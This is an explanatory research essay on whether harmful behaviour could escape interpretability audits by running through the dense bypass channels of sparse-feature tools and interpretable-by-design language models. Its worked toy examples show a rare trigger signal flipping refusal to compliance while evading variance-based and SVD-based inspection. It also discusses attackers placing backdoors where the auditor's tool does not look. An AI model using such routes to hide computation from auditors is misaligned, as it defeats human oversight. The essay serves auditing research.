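# Could unsafe computation hide in the dense bypass of an interpretable-by-design AI model?

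## Sparse features, dense channels and what is left unexplained

A neural network computes by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Training sets the rules that turn one list into the next, and even the developers cannot easily read the resulting system. Interpretability research tries to recover what the network computes in terms that a person can check. One motive is safety, because an auditor who could read the computation might find a harmful behaviour without having to find the prompt that triggers it.

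Many current methods describe a model's computation through sparse features. A sparse feature is a learned unit or direction that is active on few inputs and ideally represents one recognisable thing, such as a Polish surname or a request for malware. Some tools extract these features from a finished model, while developers train an interpretable-by-design model to have them from the start, so that people can read its internal parts. In both cases the features rarely carry all the information, and there is nearly always a dense bypass, meaning any channel that passes information on without breaking it into readable parts. An auditor who reads only the features does not see what goes through the bypass, which could in principle include the computation that decides harmful behaviour.

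### Why single neurons are hard to read

Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if they are seldom active together. High-dimensional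 spaces have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the resulting regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy result carries over to real networks, but the tools below rely on the assumption that a good deal of it does.

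### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and the skip matrix

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

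A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one activation and rebuilds it as a sum of a few features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where x is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active on this input (zero for nearly all i), and b is a constant vector. The last term, ε(x), is the reconstruction error: the true activation minus what the features and the constant rebuild. The equation always holds exactly, because ε(x) is by definition whatever is missing. Training pushes the error down while also limiting how many features may be active, and these two aims conflict, so some error remains. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, on a small model called Pythia-70M, and the error still held 1–15% of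 the variance.

A transcoder has a different target. It reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so that it stands in for a step of computation and not for a stored state. In the version of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, the formula is

TC(x) = W_dec ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input. The transcoder uses W_enc, which has one row per feature, to score how well x matches each feature. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. W_dec has one column per feature, and the transcoder adds each column to the output in proportion to that feature's score. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are constants. The reconstruction error is now MLP(x) − TC(x).

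Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a second path and called the result a skip transcoder:

f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

W₁ and b₁ produce the feature scores. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero (k was 32, 64 or 128 in the experiments). W₂ turns the surviving scores into an output, and b₂ is a constant. W_skip is an ordinary matrix that maps the whole input straight to the output, with no features in between. For any fixed set of k active features, the sparse half can respond to at most k independent directions of the input, whereas the MLP it imitates typically responds to many more. W_skip was added to make up the difference. It starts at zero, but nothing keeps it small during training, because the objective is plain squared error and the sparsity limit applies only to the features.

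Paulo and colleagues report lower error without any loss in the readability of the features, and they leave a closer analysis of the matrix to future work. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained skip transcoders on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models because they expected W_skip to take up simple linear carry-through, such as rotations, and leave new or nonlinear structure to the features. This is a reasonable expectation about how training divides the work, but it does not restrict what the matrix can hold.

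### Measuring what is left over

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the thing being rebuilt. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) writes it out in a form equivalent to

FVU = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where the xᵢ are the true activations on n inputs, the x̂ᵢ are the reconstructions and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 0. Always guessing the average scores 1, and a reconstruction can do worse than that and score above 1.

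Suppose activations have two coordinates, and four inputs give (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The average is (0, 0), and each point's squared distance from it is 101, for a total of 404. If an SAE reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly but always outputs zero for the second, each squared error is 1 and the total is 4, so the FVU is 4/404, or about 0.01. The SAE explains 99% of the variance but loses the second coordinate completely. If the model refuses a request when that coordinate is +1 and complies when it is −1, the SAE's features carry no information about the decision.

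Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of what lies outside a single dominant direction. McDougall and colleagues also point out that FVU doesn't measure how the error affects the model's later computation. For a skip transcoder, FVU compares the true output with the whole of f(x), which includes W_skip x, so a low score limits the reconstruction error but not how much passes through the skip matrix.

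### Which bypasses belong to the model

Designers include some dense bypasses on purpose. The skip matrix, W_skip, is one, and others occur in models with a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes the model express its prediction through named concepts. No fixed list of concepts covers everything in the input, so designers often add a side channel, an unlabelled path that recovers the lost accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reviews such designs and presents a new one, Steerling-8B, in which a residual term adds back what the concepts miss. Such a side channel or residual term is part of the model, so removing it changes what the model computes. By contrast, the model runs without the skip matrix, which belongs to a tool and only approximates work that the MLP does differently.

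Reconstruction error is what an approximation fails to capture, not a design choice. It depends on the tool, since a different SAE on the same model would leave a different error. But its contents come from the model. In an SAE, the error ε(x) is part of the activation that later layers read, so Marks and colleagues treat it as a component of the model's computation alongside the features.

This distinction affects how far a reading can be trusted. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that most published readings describe the stand-in network and not the model. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the twenty most active SAE features before and after. In GPT-2's worst layer, at most 27% of the features that appeared in either set appeared in both. The SAE does not account for all of this change, because GPT-2 itself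 changed its predicted next token on 21% of such paraphrases.

Lastly, a bypass can arise unintentionally. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of a transformer's MLPs so that more neurons would respond to one understandable thing, and in blinded tests more of them did. The change alone hurt performance, but adding a normalisation step after it restored performance. That step is part of the model, and because it rescales activations, it can enlarge small values that the new function had suppressed. *Softmax Linear Units* reports some evidence that the method made certain features readable by hiding others.

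Some tools also leave attention unexplained. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of how features influence one another on a given prompt, but treat where the model attends as fixed. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features that are active after the correct option. It did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step went through attention.

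A bypass can be avoided. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built a transformer of GPT-2's size in which later computation acts only on features that pass through a sparse bottleneck. This adds training overhead, which they describe as manageable.

### Unsafe computation and how it could get there

Most of what a bypass carries probably wouldn't interest an auditor. Unsafe computation here means computation that decides when or whether the model does harm and that an auditor would want to see. It need not cause harm when someone is looking. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a scrambled request for an Office macro that hunts for passwords, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active, but when the researchers tried to trace their origin, nearly every node on the scrambled words was reconstruction error,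 so they couldn't read that part of the computation behind the refusal.

Someone could plant unsafe computation in a bypass as a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular input condition, called the trigger. An attacker who knows which tool the auditor uses has a reason to put the backdoor in a part of the model that the tool doesn't cover.

Training could also push unsafe computation into the bypass without anyone intending it. If the readable features have to match labels or stay few in number, and the bypass has no such constraint, the bypass is the easier route for computation that lowers the training loss but does not fit the labels. Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off their residual term during training to discourage reliance on it. The pressure to use the bypass exists only if it is present while the model trains. An SAE that researchers fit to a finished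 model cannot have shaped that model, unless developers later train the model against the SAE's readings.

Computation could also end up in the bypass because it is rare. SAE training minimises average error, and omitting a feature that is active on one token in ten million barely raises that average, so a dictionary of limited size will tend to leave it out. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which the frequency of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predicted whether SAEs learned features for them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) addresses this with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, but its diagrams of a classifier's computation still include error terms with a causal effect on the output. Rare computation can be missed without any adversary, and many of the behaviours that auditors worry about are rare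 in ordinary text. Rarity is also the most tractable of these causes, since larger dictionaries and better-chosen data should help, though not necessarily against an attacker who adapts to them.

### The question in testable form

Given the sparse features, does the bypass still change harmful behaviour? The direct way to find out is ablation: removing or overwriting one part of a computation to see what changes. Let s stand for the values of the sparse features on some prompt, z for the contents of the bypass, and m for a measure of harmful behaviour, for example the log probability that the model complies with a dangerous request minus the log probability that it refuses. The tester keeps s as it is, replaces z with some z′, and records

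Δ = m(s, z′) − m(s, z)

The replacement z′ may be zero, the average of z over many prompts, or the value of z on a different prompt. In the four-point example above, s is the first coordinate and z is the second. Changing z from +1 to −1 turns a refusal into compliance and leaves s unchanged.

Overwriting the bypass can damage the model in general, so a change in harmful behaviour means little without a comparison on harmless tasks. Features in later layers may also change in response, which would make part of the bypass's influence readable there. A test therefore has to state which features it holds fixed.

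A version that takes less work uses statistics alone. Across many prompts, the tester checks whether adding z to s improves the prediction of m, that is, whether z is related to the statistical residual (the observed value of m minus the value predicted by a model fitted on s). This needs no intervention, but it is weaker evidence because, as Madsen and colleagues note, a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can decode from its activations. Both versions depend on the choice of prompts. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, Δ can stay at zero whatever the bypass contains.

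## What a linear channel can compute, and what its weights show

A skip matrix, the simplest kind of dense bypass, multiplies the input by fixed numbers and adds up the results. It can matter for safety even though a linear map can't do the logic needed to cause harm only under certain conditions. That logic can happen earlier in the model, with the skip matrix carrying the result, or later, with the skip matrix carrying the inputs.

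### Computing a signal and carrying it

Take two bits, u and v, each 0 or 1. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant) has the form f(u, v) = αu + βv + γ. Every such map satisfies

f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)

because both sides equal α + β + 2γ. For AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. For XOR, which is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. So no affine map computes either of them.

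A single nonlinear unit after the map is enough for both:

AND(u, v) = ReLU(u + v − 1)

XOR(u, v) = u + v − 2 ReLU(u + v − 1)

If both bits are 1, the ReLU term is 1, which gives 1 for AND and 2 − 2 = 0 for XOR. Otherwise the ReLU term is 0, which leaves AND at 0 and XOR at u + v. Both formulas depend only on the sum u + v, so a linear channel that passes on this one number gives the later unit all the input it needs.

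Suppose a backdoor fires when a prompt both asks for code (u) and mentions a certain company (v). Because the channel is linear, it can't compute the AND of u and v itself, but it can carry the signals the backdoor needs. It could carry u and v separately, each harmless on its own, for a later layer to combine, or it could carry the AND after an earlier layer has computed it.

"Linear" also has a weaker sense. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that, for any given input sequence, a set of matrices applied to the input embeddings reproduces a language model's output to numerical precision. Those matrices change with the sequence, and the model's logic lies in how they change. A skip matrix is the same for every input, so it can't switch anything on or off by itself.

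### A rare signal with almost no variance

Suppose a layer's output has three axes, with 10a on axis 1, 8b on axis 2 and 0.5t on axis 3. The values a and b are fair coin flips, while t is 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Earlier layers have computed t, for instance by detecting a trigger. The sparse features capture a and b, and the bypass carries t.

A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying it by c multiplies the variance by c². This gives:

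| Signal | Values on its axis | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 or 10 | 100 × 0.25 = 25 | 61% |
| b | 0 or 8 | 64 × 0.25 = 16 | 39% |
| t | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.000999 ≈ 0.00025 | 0.0006% |

The share due to t is about 6 in a million. If the auditor ignored the bypass, the features would still have an FVU of 0.000006, which almost anyone would call a perfect reconstruction.

Suppose a unit in a later layer multiplies the value on axis 3 by 12, subtracts 4, and applies a ReLU. Before the ReLU, its value is −4 when t = 0 and 12 × 0.5 − 4 = 2 when t = 1. The unit therefore outputs 0 on 999 inputs and 2 on the thousandth. If that output turns a refusal into compliance, then t controls the harmful behaviour. Deleting the bypass would keep the unit's value before the ReLU at −4 on every input.

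The variance of t is about 100,000 times smaller than that of a. A factor of 400 comes from its size (0.5 against 10) and a factor of 250 from its rarity. Neither protects the user who sends the one prompt in a thousand where t is 1, because the later unit's weight of 12 makes up for the small size, and rarity makes no difference once that prompt is sent.

### Reading the matrix direction by direction

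If the bypass is a skip matrix, the auditor can inspect all of it without running the model on a single prompt. The standard method is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁w₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂w₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the input lies along a read direction rᵢ, multiplies that amount by a singular value σᵢ, and outputs the result along a write direction wᵢ. The read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions. By convention, the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank, which is how many independent directions of the input the matrix can pass on.

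Researchers already read models' own weights this way. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) splits the weight matrices of MLPs into such pieces without training a separate tool. *Beyond Components* (2025) does something similar for attention heads and MLPs, and finds several independent computations within a single component. One way to label a write direction is to multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each vocabulary word. The highest-scoring words often have something in common.

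Such directions can affect what a network does. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, fitted an affine map to it and took the SVD of that map. They then removed the leading read directions from the test images. Removing four reduced the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten of the 784 dimensions left it near chance, although people could still recognise the digits. Removing the largest directions first worked well here because the affine map fitted the network well and every digit was common.

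It works less well in the toy model. The layer's input holds a, b and t on three axes. If the sparse features supply 10a and 8b, the skip matrix has only one nonzero entry, 0.5, and its SVD isolates t. But the training objective doesn't require this split. The skip matrix can carry all three signals, even if some features still respond to a and b. Its singular values are then 10, 8 and 0.5, and t comes last, with 0.15% of the sum of their squares.

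That is still 250 times its share of the variance, because the weights are not scaled by how often an input occurs. Reading the weights therefore removes the effect of rarity but not of small size. A real skip matrix may have thousands of directions, and an auditor who labelled the hundred largest would not reach one like t.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) gives a reason not to ignore a matrix's smallest singular values. It compares the singular values of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama with those that random matrix theory predicts for an untrained matrix. It finds that trained matrices depart from the prediction among the smallest singular values as well as the largest, which suggests that training stored something in both. These are the models' own matrices, not skip matrices, but the same caution seems sensible for skip matrices.

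SVD also has trouble separating signals. If a second, harmless signal also had a singular value of 0.5, the SVD could return two mixtures of it and t, since any rotation of the pair is equally valid. The SVD's directions must also be perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, whereas a model can use many more through superposition.

An auditor can do better by asking what later layers read. In the toy model the later unit's weights on the three axes are (0, 0, 12). Multiplying them by the skip matrix gives (0, 0, 6), so of the three inputs only t affects this unit. The same calculation works for sparse features. Dunefsky and colleagues separate each influence between transcoder features into a factor that depends on the input and one that doesn't. For a path through a skip matrix, the influence of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is

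fᵢ(x) × (eⱼᵀ W_skip dᵢ)

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, dᵢ is the direction it writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. The part in brackets depends only on weights.

However, there are many such products. The smallest transcoders that McDougall and colleagues trained have about 16,000 features per layer, so there are more than 250 million pairs between two layers, and most of them may be meaningless. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tried this kind of reading on a related tool, which replaces an MLP with many small linear maps, each with a gate that turns it on for only a few inputs. They multiplied the maps into SAE features on either side and found the results difficult to interpret, presumably because of interference. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so a pair can have a sizeable product even if the two are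 never active together. To discard those pairs, the auditor needs data on which features occur together.

### Comparing the matrix with the layer it imitates

The auditor can also work out what a skip matrix ought to contain. For a layer f, the affine map Ax + c with the smallest mean squared error has a known formula, which Belrose and Rigg use in this form (with the matrices transposed):

A = Cov(f(x), x) Cov(x)⁻¹

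c = E[f(x)] − A E[x]

Cov(x) holds the covariances among the input's coordinates, Cov(f(x), x) holds those between output and input coordinates, and E means the average over inputs.

A skip transcoder adds a sparse part, S(x), to the matrix. For any given S, the best skip matrix is the one that fits what S leaves over, MLP(x) − S(x). Putting this into the formula gives

W_skip = A − A_S

where A belongs to the best affine approximation of the MLP and A_S to that of the sparse part. The auditor can compute both and check the difference against the matrix in the tool. A match would confirm that the skip matrix holds just the linear part of the layer that the features don't supply. It would not show that this part is harmless. In the toy model t belongs to A, and an ideally trained skip matrix would carry it.

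The formula also implies that, after ideal training, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the layer's input. The features and the skip matrix would together carry all of a signal like t, which the input already contains. The error would contain only what the layer itself computes nonlinearly.

Actual training can fall well short of this. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) found that a linear map trained for 3,000 steps on GPT-2's second MLP explained about 25% of the output variance, while the exact formula gave 95%. The input varies far more in some directions than in others, and plain gradient descent learns the low-variance directions last. In the toy model, gradient descent would learn the entry for t about 250 times more slowly than the entry for a, so t could end up partly in the skip matrix and partly in the error, depending on when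 training stopped.

How much a skip matrix should carry varies greatly from layer to layer. Whipp computed the best affine map for all twelve MLPs in each of three small models. In GPT-2, it explained 99.6% of the variance for the third MLP and 22% for the ninth. For the second MLP, it explained 95% in GPT-2 but 45% in Pythia-160m, which has the same width and activation function. In two layers of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, it explained only 4–7%, though Whipp regards that test as only indicative.

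A high percentage of the fit can also be a small share of the variance. In GPT-2's third MLP, a single direction achieves at least 90% of the fit, but the map explains just 16% of the variance of the median output coordinate. Whipp considers the raw SVD of such a matrix uninformative because a few coordinates with huge values set the scale, and instead looks for the smallest rank that achieves 90% of the full fit. This handles the scale problem but still ranks directions by variance. In the toy model, two directions are enough to reach 90%, and t is again left out.

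An affine map can fit an MLP closely and still miss something the model needs to predict text well. In llama-160m, the best affine map explained 96% of the first MLP's variance, but when Whipp replaced the MLP with the map, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 76 from a baseline of about 41.

The formula needs averages over inputs, so a rare signal can also disappear at this stage. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) fits its affine maps on 10,000 tokens, which would probably not include a signal that is on for one token in a million. Belrose and Rigg avoid sampling by assuming that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians, then solving for the averages exactly. They acknowledge that this won't suit every application, and it clearly doesn't suit a rare trigger. The standard deviation of t is about 0.03, so a single Gaussian with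 the same mean and variance would put t = 1 more than 30 standard deviations from the mean. The later unit in the toy model computes ReLU(6t − 4), which equals 2t exactly on the values t really takes, 0 and 1. Under this Gaussian, the unit's best affine approximation barely depends on t.

A designer could instead limit the rank of the skip matrix, which would give an auditor fewer directions to read but could still leave room for t, since carrying t takes only one direction. One direction can also carry more than one bit. For example, u + 2v has a different value for each of the four combinations of u and v. Training with a rank limit would also tend to keep the directions that reduce the error most, which would push t out of the matrix and into the reconstruction error.

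Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, saw a similar displacement when they forced each feature of a skip transcoder to be either fully on or fully off. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the number of uninterpretable features that were active very often also rose, and one of these was active on over half of all tokens. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these features took over information that activation strength had previously carried.

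### Why the reconstruction error can do more

The reconstruction error of a skip transcoder is the original nonlinear MLP layer minus the transcoder's approximation, so it has no weights of its own to decompose. The approximation's weights are known, but interpreting the error is still as hard as interpreting the MLP. If no sparse feature responds to something the MLP computes, everything except its linear part is in the error. The error therefore has the same capacity as the MLP.

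A change to the toy model shows the difference. Suppose that t does not arrive from upstream, and that this layer computes it as the AND of two independent bits, u and v, each of which is 1 on one input in 32. Then t is 1 on about one input in 1,000, as before. The best affine approximation of t is

u/32 + v/32 − 1/1024

which is only about 0.06 when both bits are 1. If the skip matrix supplied just this much, the later unit would compute 12 × 0.5 × 0.06 − 4, or about −3.6, and stay silent. Unless a sparse feature picks up the AND, 94% of the signal on the triggering input is in the reconstruction error, and no amount of reading the skip matrix will find it.

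An SAE's error can hold even more, because the SAE reconstructs an activation to which every earlier layer has contributed. At a late layer, the error can contain the result of anything the model has computed by then.

Some tools keep the error so that their account of a prompt stays exact. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to use a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. In a full replacement model, the transcoder's predictions replace the MLP outputs. A local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back, which restores the original outputs. The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published in the Transformer Circuits Thread show these errors as separate nodes. They show what an error node influences, but not what produced it.

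Lindsey, Chen and colleagues suggest a way to interpret part of this. Their gated linear maps let an SAE's error be written as a sum of terms, each pairing a feature from the previous layer with a map that acted on it. Some of these pairs might represent concepts too rare to get their own SAE feature. They had not yet tried this method.

### Is the skip matrix harmless in practice?

There is a good case that a linear map is mostly the right way to describe what the bypass carries. With at most 128 active features, the transcoders of Paulo and colleagues could follow only 128 directions at a time, whereas Whipp needed 376 to get 90% of the best affine fit for the first MLP of Pythia-160m. Without a skip matrix, the transcoder would have to use its features to copy that map, and would still copy it badly. McDougall and colleagues add that models sometimes spread one feature over several layers.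 They regard a linear map as a more faithful description of what carries through between layers than a new set of features at each layer.

The skip matrix also adds no mystery of its own. If an SAE splits the layer's input x into features with directions vᵢ, a constant b′ and an error ε(x), the matrix acts on each part separately:

W_skip x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) W_skip vᵢ + W_skip b′ + W_skip ε(x)

The matrix maps each readable feature to a known direction, and only the last term remains unread. If an earlier feature represents t, the auditor can trace it through the matrix to the later unit. In that case, only someone who examines a single layer's features would miss t.

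If no earlier feature represents t, then t enters as part of ε(x) and the matrix passes it on. Other errors may pass through in the same way. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint post from August 2025 by researchers at five organisations, compares transcoders with and without skip matrices. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that on GPT-2 the skip matrices lowered reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the resulting circuit graphs. They believe the matrices may be transferring errors from earlier layers and amplifying their effect.

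The skip matrix may also make it less likely that t gets a feature at all. In the toy model without a skip matrix, a feature for t would reduce the mean squared error by 0.00025. That reduction is tiny next to a total variance of 41, but it favors creating the feature. Once a skip matrix carries t, the feature would not reduce the error at all. The same is true of any signal that is already linearly present in the layer's input. Researchers could check how much this matters in practice, because McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without skip matrices. They could start with features that appear only in the versions without one.

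Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or a direction-by-direction analysis of any trained skip matrix. Paulo and colleagues left that analysis to future work, and Quirke and colleagues, an overlapping team, used skip matrices without examining their contents. McDougall and colleagues measured how much the matrices improve reconstruction. Whipp's study comes closest, but it covers affine maps fitted directly to MLPs, with no sparse features alongside them. The benign view therefore plausibly describes what most of a skip matrix does, but it remains untested for small directions like the one that carries t.

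## Language models built to be readable: what their bypasses carry

Developers of language models built to be readable can try to close the bypass. In the two designs with the most direct evidence, closing it made the model clearly worse, and the developers kept or reopened the bypass.

### How a normalisation step undid part of SoLU

*Softmax Linear Units* replaced the usual activation function in a transformer's MLPs with

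SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of values that reach a layer's neurons. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest values. SoLU then multiplies each value by its share. The paper gives three examples, with rounded outputs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

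Large values suppress small ones. A feature on a single neuron gets through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour features that have a neuron to themselves, which are the ones a person can read.

With the new function alone, SoLU models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. Adding layer normalisation (LayerNorm) after the function removed this loss. Each SoLU model, from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, then matched an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

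LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of values and divides by their standard deviation, so shrinking the whole list beforehand doesn't change the result. The evenly spread example above is a special case because subtracting the average leaves only zeros, so a feature spread over four neurons as (1, 1, −1, −1) shows the effect better. SoLU turns it into about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns that back into (1, 1, −1, −1). The same two steps turn the single-neuron feature (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). LayerNorm makes the two vectors equally long, although the spread-out one was only a sixth as long as the other after SoLU.

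The researchers read the neurons before LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature looks negligible, but the rest of the model receives the values after it. They note that the softmax denominator cancels inside LayerNorm, so a model with x · exp(x) in place of SoLU would compute exactly the same outputs. Some of the suppression that makes the neurons look tidy therefore has no effect on what the model does. The suppression still works when a single-neuron feature is also active, because that feature is much stronger and the spread-out one remains small after LayerNorm. This means the spread-out features have a large effect mainly when no single-neuron feature is active.

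To measure readability, some of the paper's authors looked at about 20 text snippets for each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as readable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the readable share from roughly 35% to 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. With 60 neurons per model, the 64-layer difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

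One author also checked whether features were getting through LayerNorm unseen. He took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After LayerNorm, far more of the weak activations were unrelated to either word. This is what one would expect if LayerNorm lets spread-out features back in, but it is modest evidence because the check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron.

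The researchers later lost confidence in their readability measure, which relied on each neuron's strongest activations. These show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is strongly active. Further experiments made the researchers doubt that this says much about its weaker activations, at least once designers optimise for the measure. This is a serious problem here because the other features seem to be in the weak activations.

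Nobody traced a particular behaviour through this channel. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed the spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them, which is the main evidence that the channel matters. LayerNorm may also have helped by making training more stable, which was the original reason for adding it.

### How Steerling-8B splits its predictions

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, has an explicit bypass. It is a model with 8 billion parameters that writes text by filling in masked tokens, 64 at a time. Its final hidden state h is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which an output matrix turns into token scores. Between the hidden state and this matrix, Madsen and colleagues inserted a concept module, which computes

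h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The vector k̂ is a weighted sum of 33,732 known concepts. An automatic annotator labelled the training text with these concepts before training began. The vector û is a weighted sum of 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual term, ε = h − k̂ − û, has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction error.

The output matrix receives h̄. Because the matrix is linear, the score of any token y splits exactly into three parts:

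ℓ_y = k̂·w_y + û·w_y + ε·w_y

where w_y is the matrix's row for that token. The first two parts split further into one contribution per concept. In the finished model at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts are active at a time, so a person can list everything that raised or lowered a score, apart from what came through ε.

Several parts of the training push information out of ε. A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the labelled concepts leave over, and dropout randomly switches off the residual term. Guide Labs raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 for mid-training, a shorter second phase on selected data.

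An independence loss discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information:

L = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(N − 1))

Here Φ holds the known part k̂ for N masked tokens, with the average subtracted, and Ψ holds the unknown part û in the same form. The hidden state has d entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The loss is zero when no coordinate of one part is correlated with any coordinate of the other. In mid-training, the developers added a second term of the same kind for ε and k̂, because the original loss did not constrain ε.

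This second term limits how much ε overlaps with the labelled concepts, but not how much ε may contain. It does not penalize a signal unrelated to any labelled concept. Even a signal that depends entirely on labelled concepts can escape the penalty, since the term penalizes only linear relationships. For example, if u and v are two labelled concepts that behave like independent coin flips, u XOR v is uncorrelated with both, so ε could carry it without penalty.

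To save parameters and computation, Guide Labs also made each unknown concept's direction a combination of 256 shared directions, so û always stays within a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Only the known concepts and the residual term can represent anything outside that subspace. In a test at about a billion parameters, this restriction lowered the share of the output that went through concepts from about 90% to 80%, roughly doubling the bypass's share. Benchmark scores did not change, so they would not have revealed the increase.

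### How much goes through the residual term

Madsen and colleagues measure that share with a quantity they call concept contribution:

(|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y|) / (|k̂·w_y| + |û·w_y| + |ε·w_y|)

They average it over predictions on held-out text. It rose at each stage of Steerling-8B's training, although the known and unknown parts overlapped most in the final, instruction-tuned model:

| | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
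|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Share of the residual term | 0.149 | 0.124 | 0.107 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Concept contribution also rises with scale. The developers trained smaller models across three orders of magnitude of compute and fitted curves to the results. A curve based on compute alone approaches 1, which would mean that the bypass's share shrinks toward zero, but this curve explains only about half of the variation among the smaller diffusion models. A curve that treats model size and amount of training text separately explains 88% of the variation and levels off at 0.864, with a 90% interval of 0.852 to 0.882. On that curve, the bypass would still contribute more than a tenth of the total however large the model became. For Steerling-8B after mid-training, the first curve predicted 0.915 and the second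 0.844. The measured value, 0.876, is about equally far from both, so it doesn't show which curve is right.

A high concept contribution doesn't mean that concepts decide what the model does. Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the model is choosing between "Sorry" and "Sure" as its first word:

| Token | Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5.0 | 3.0 | −0.6 | 7.4 |
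| "Sure" | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 8.1 |

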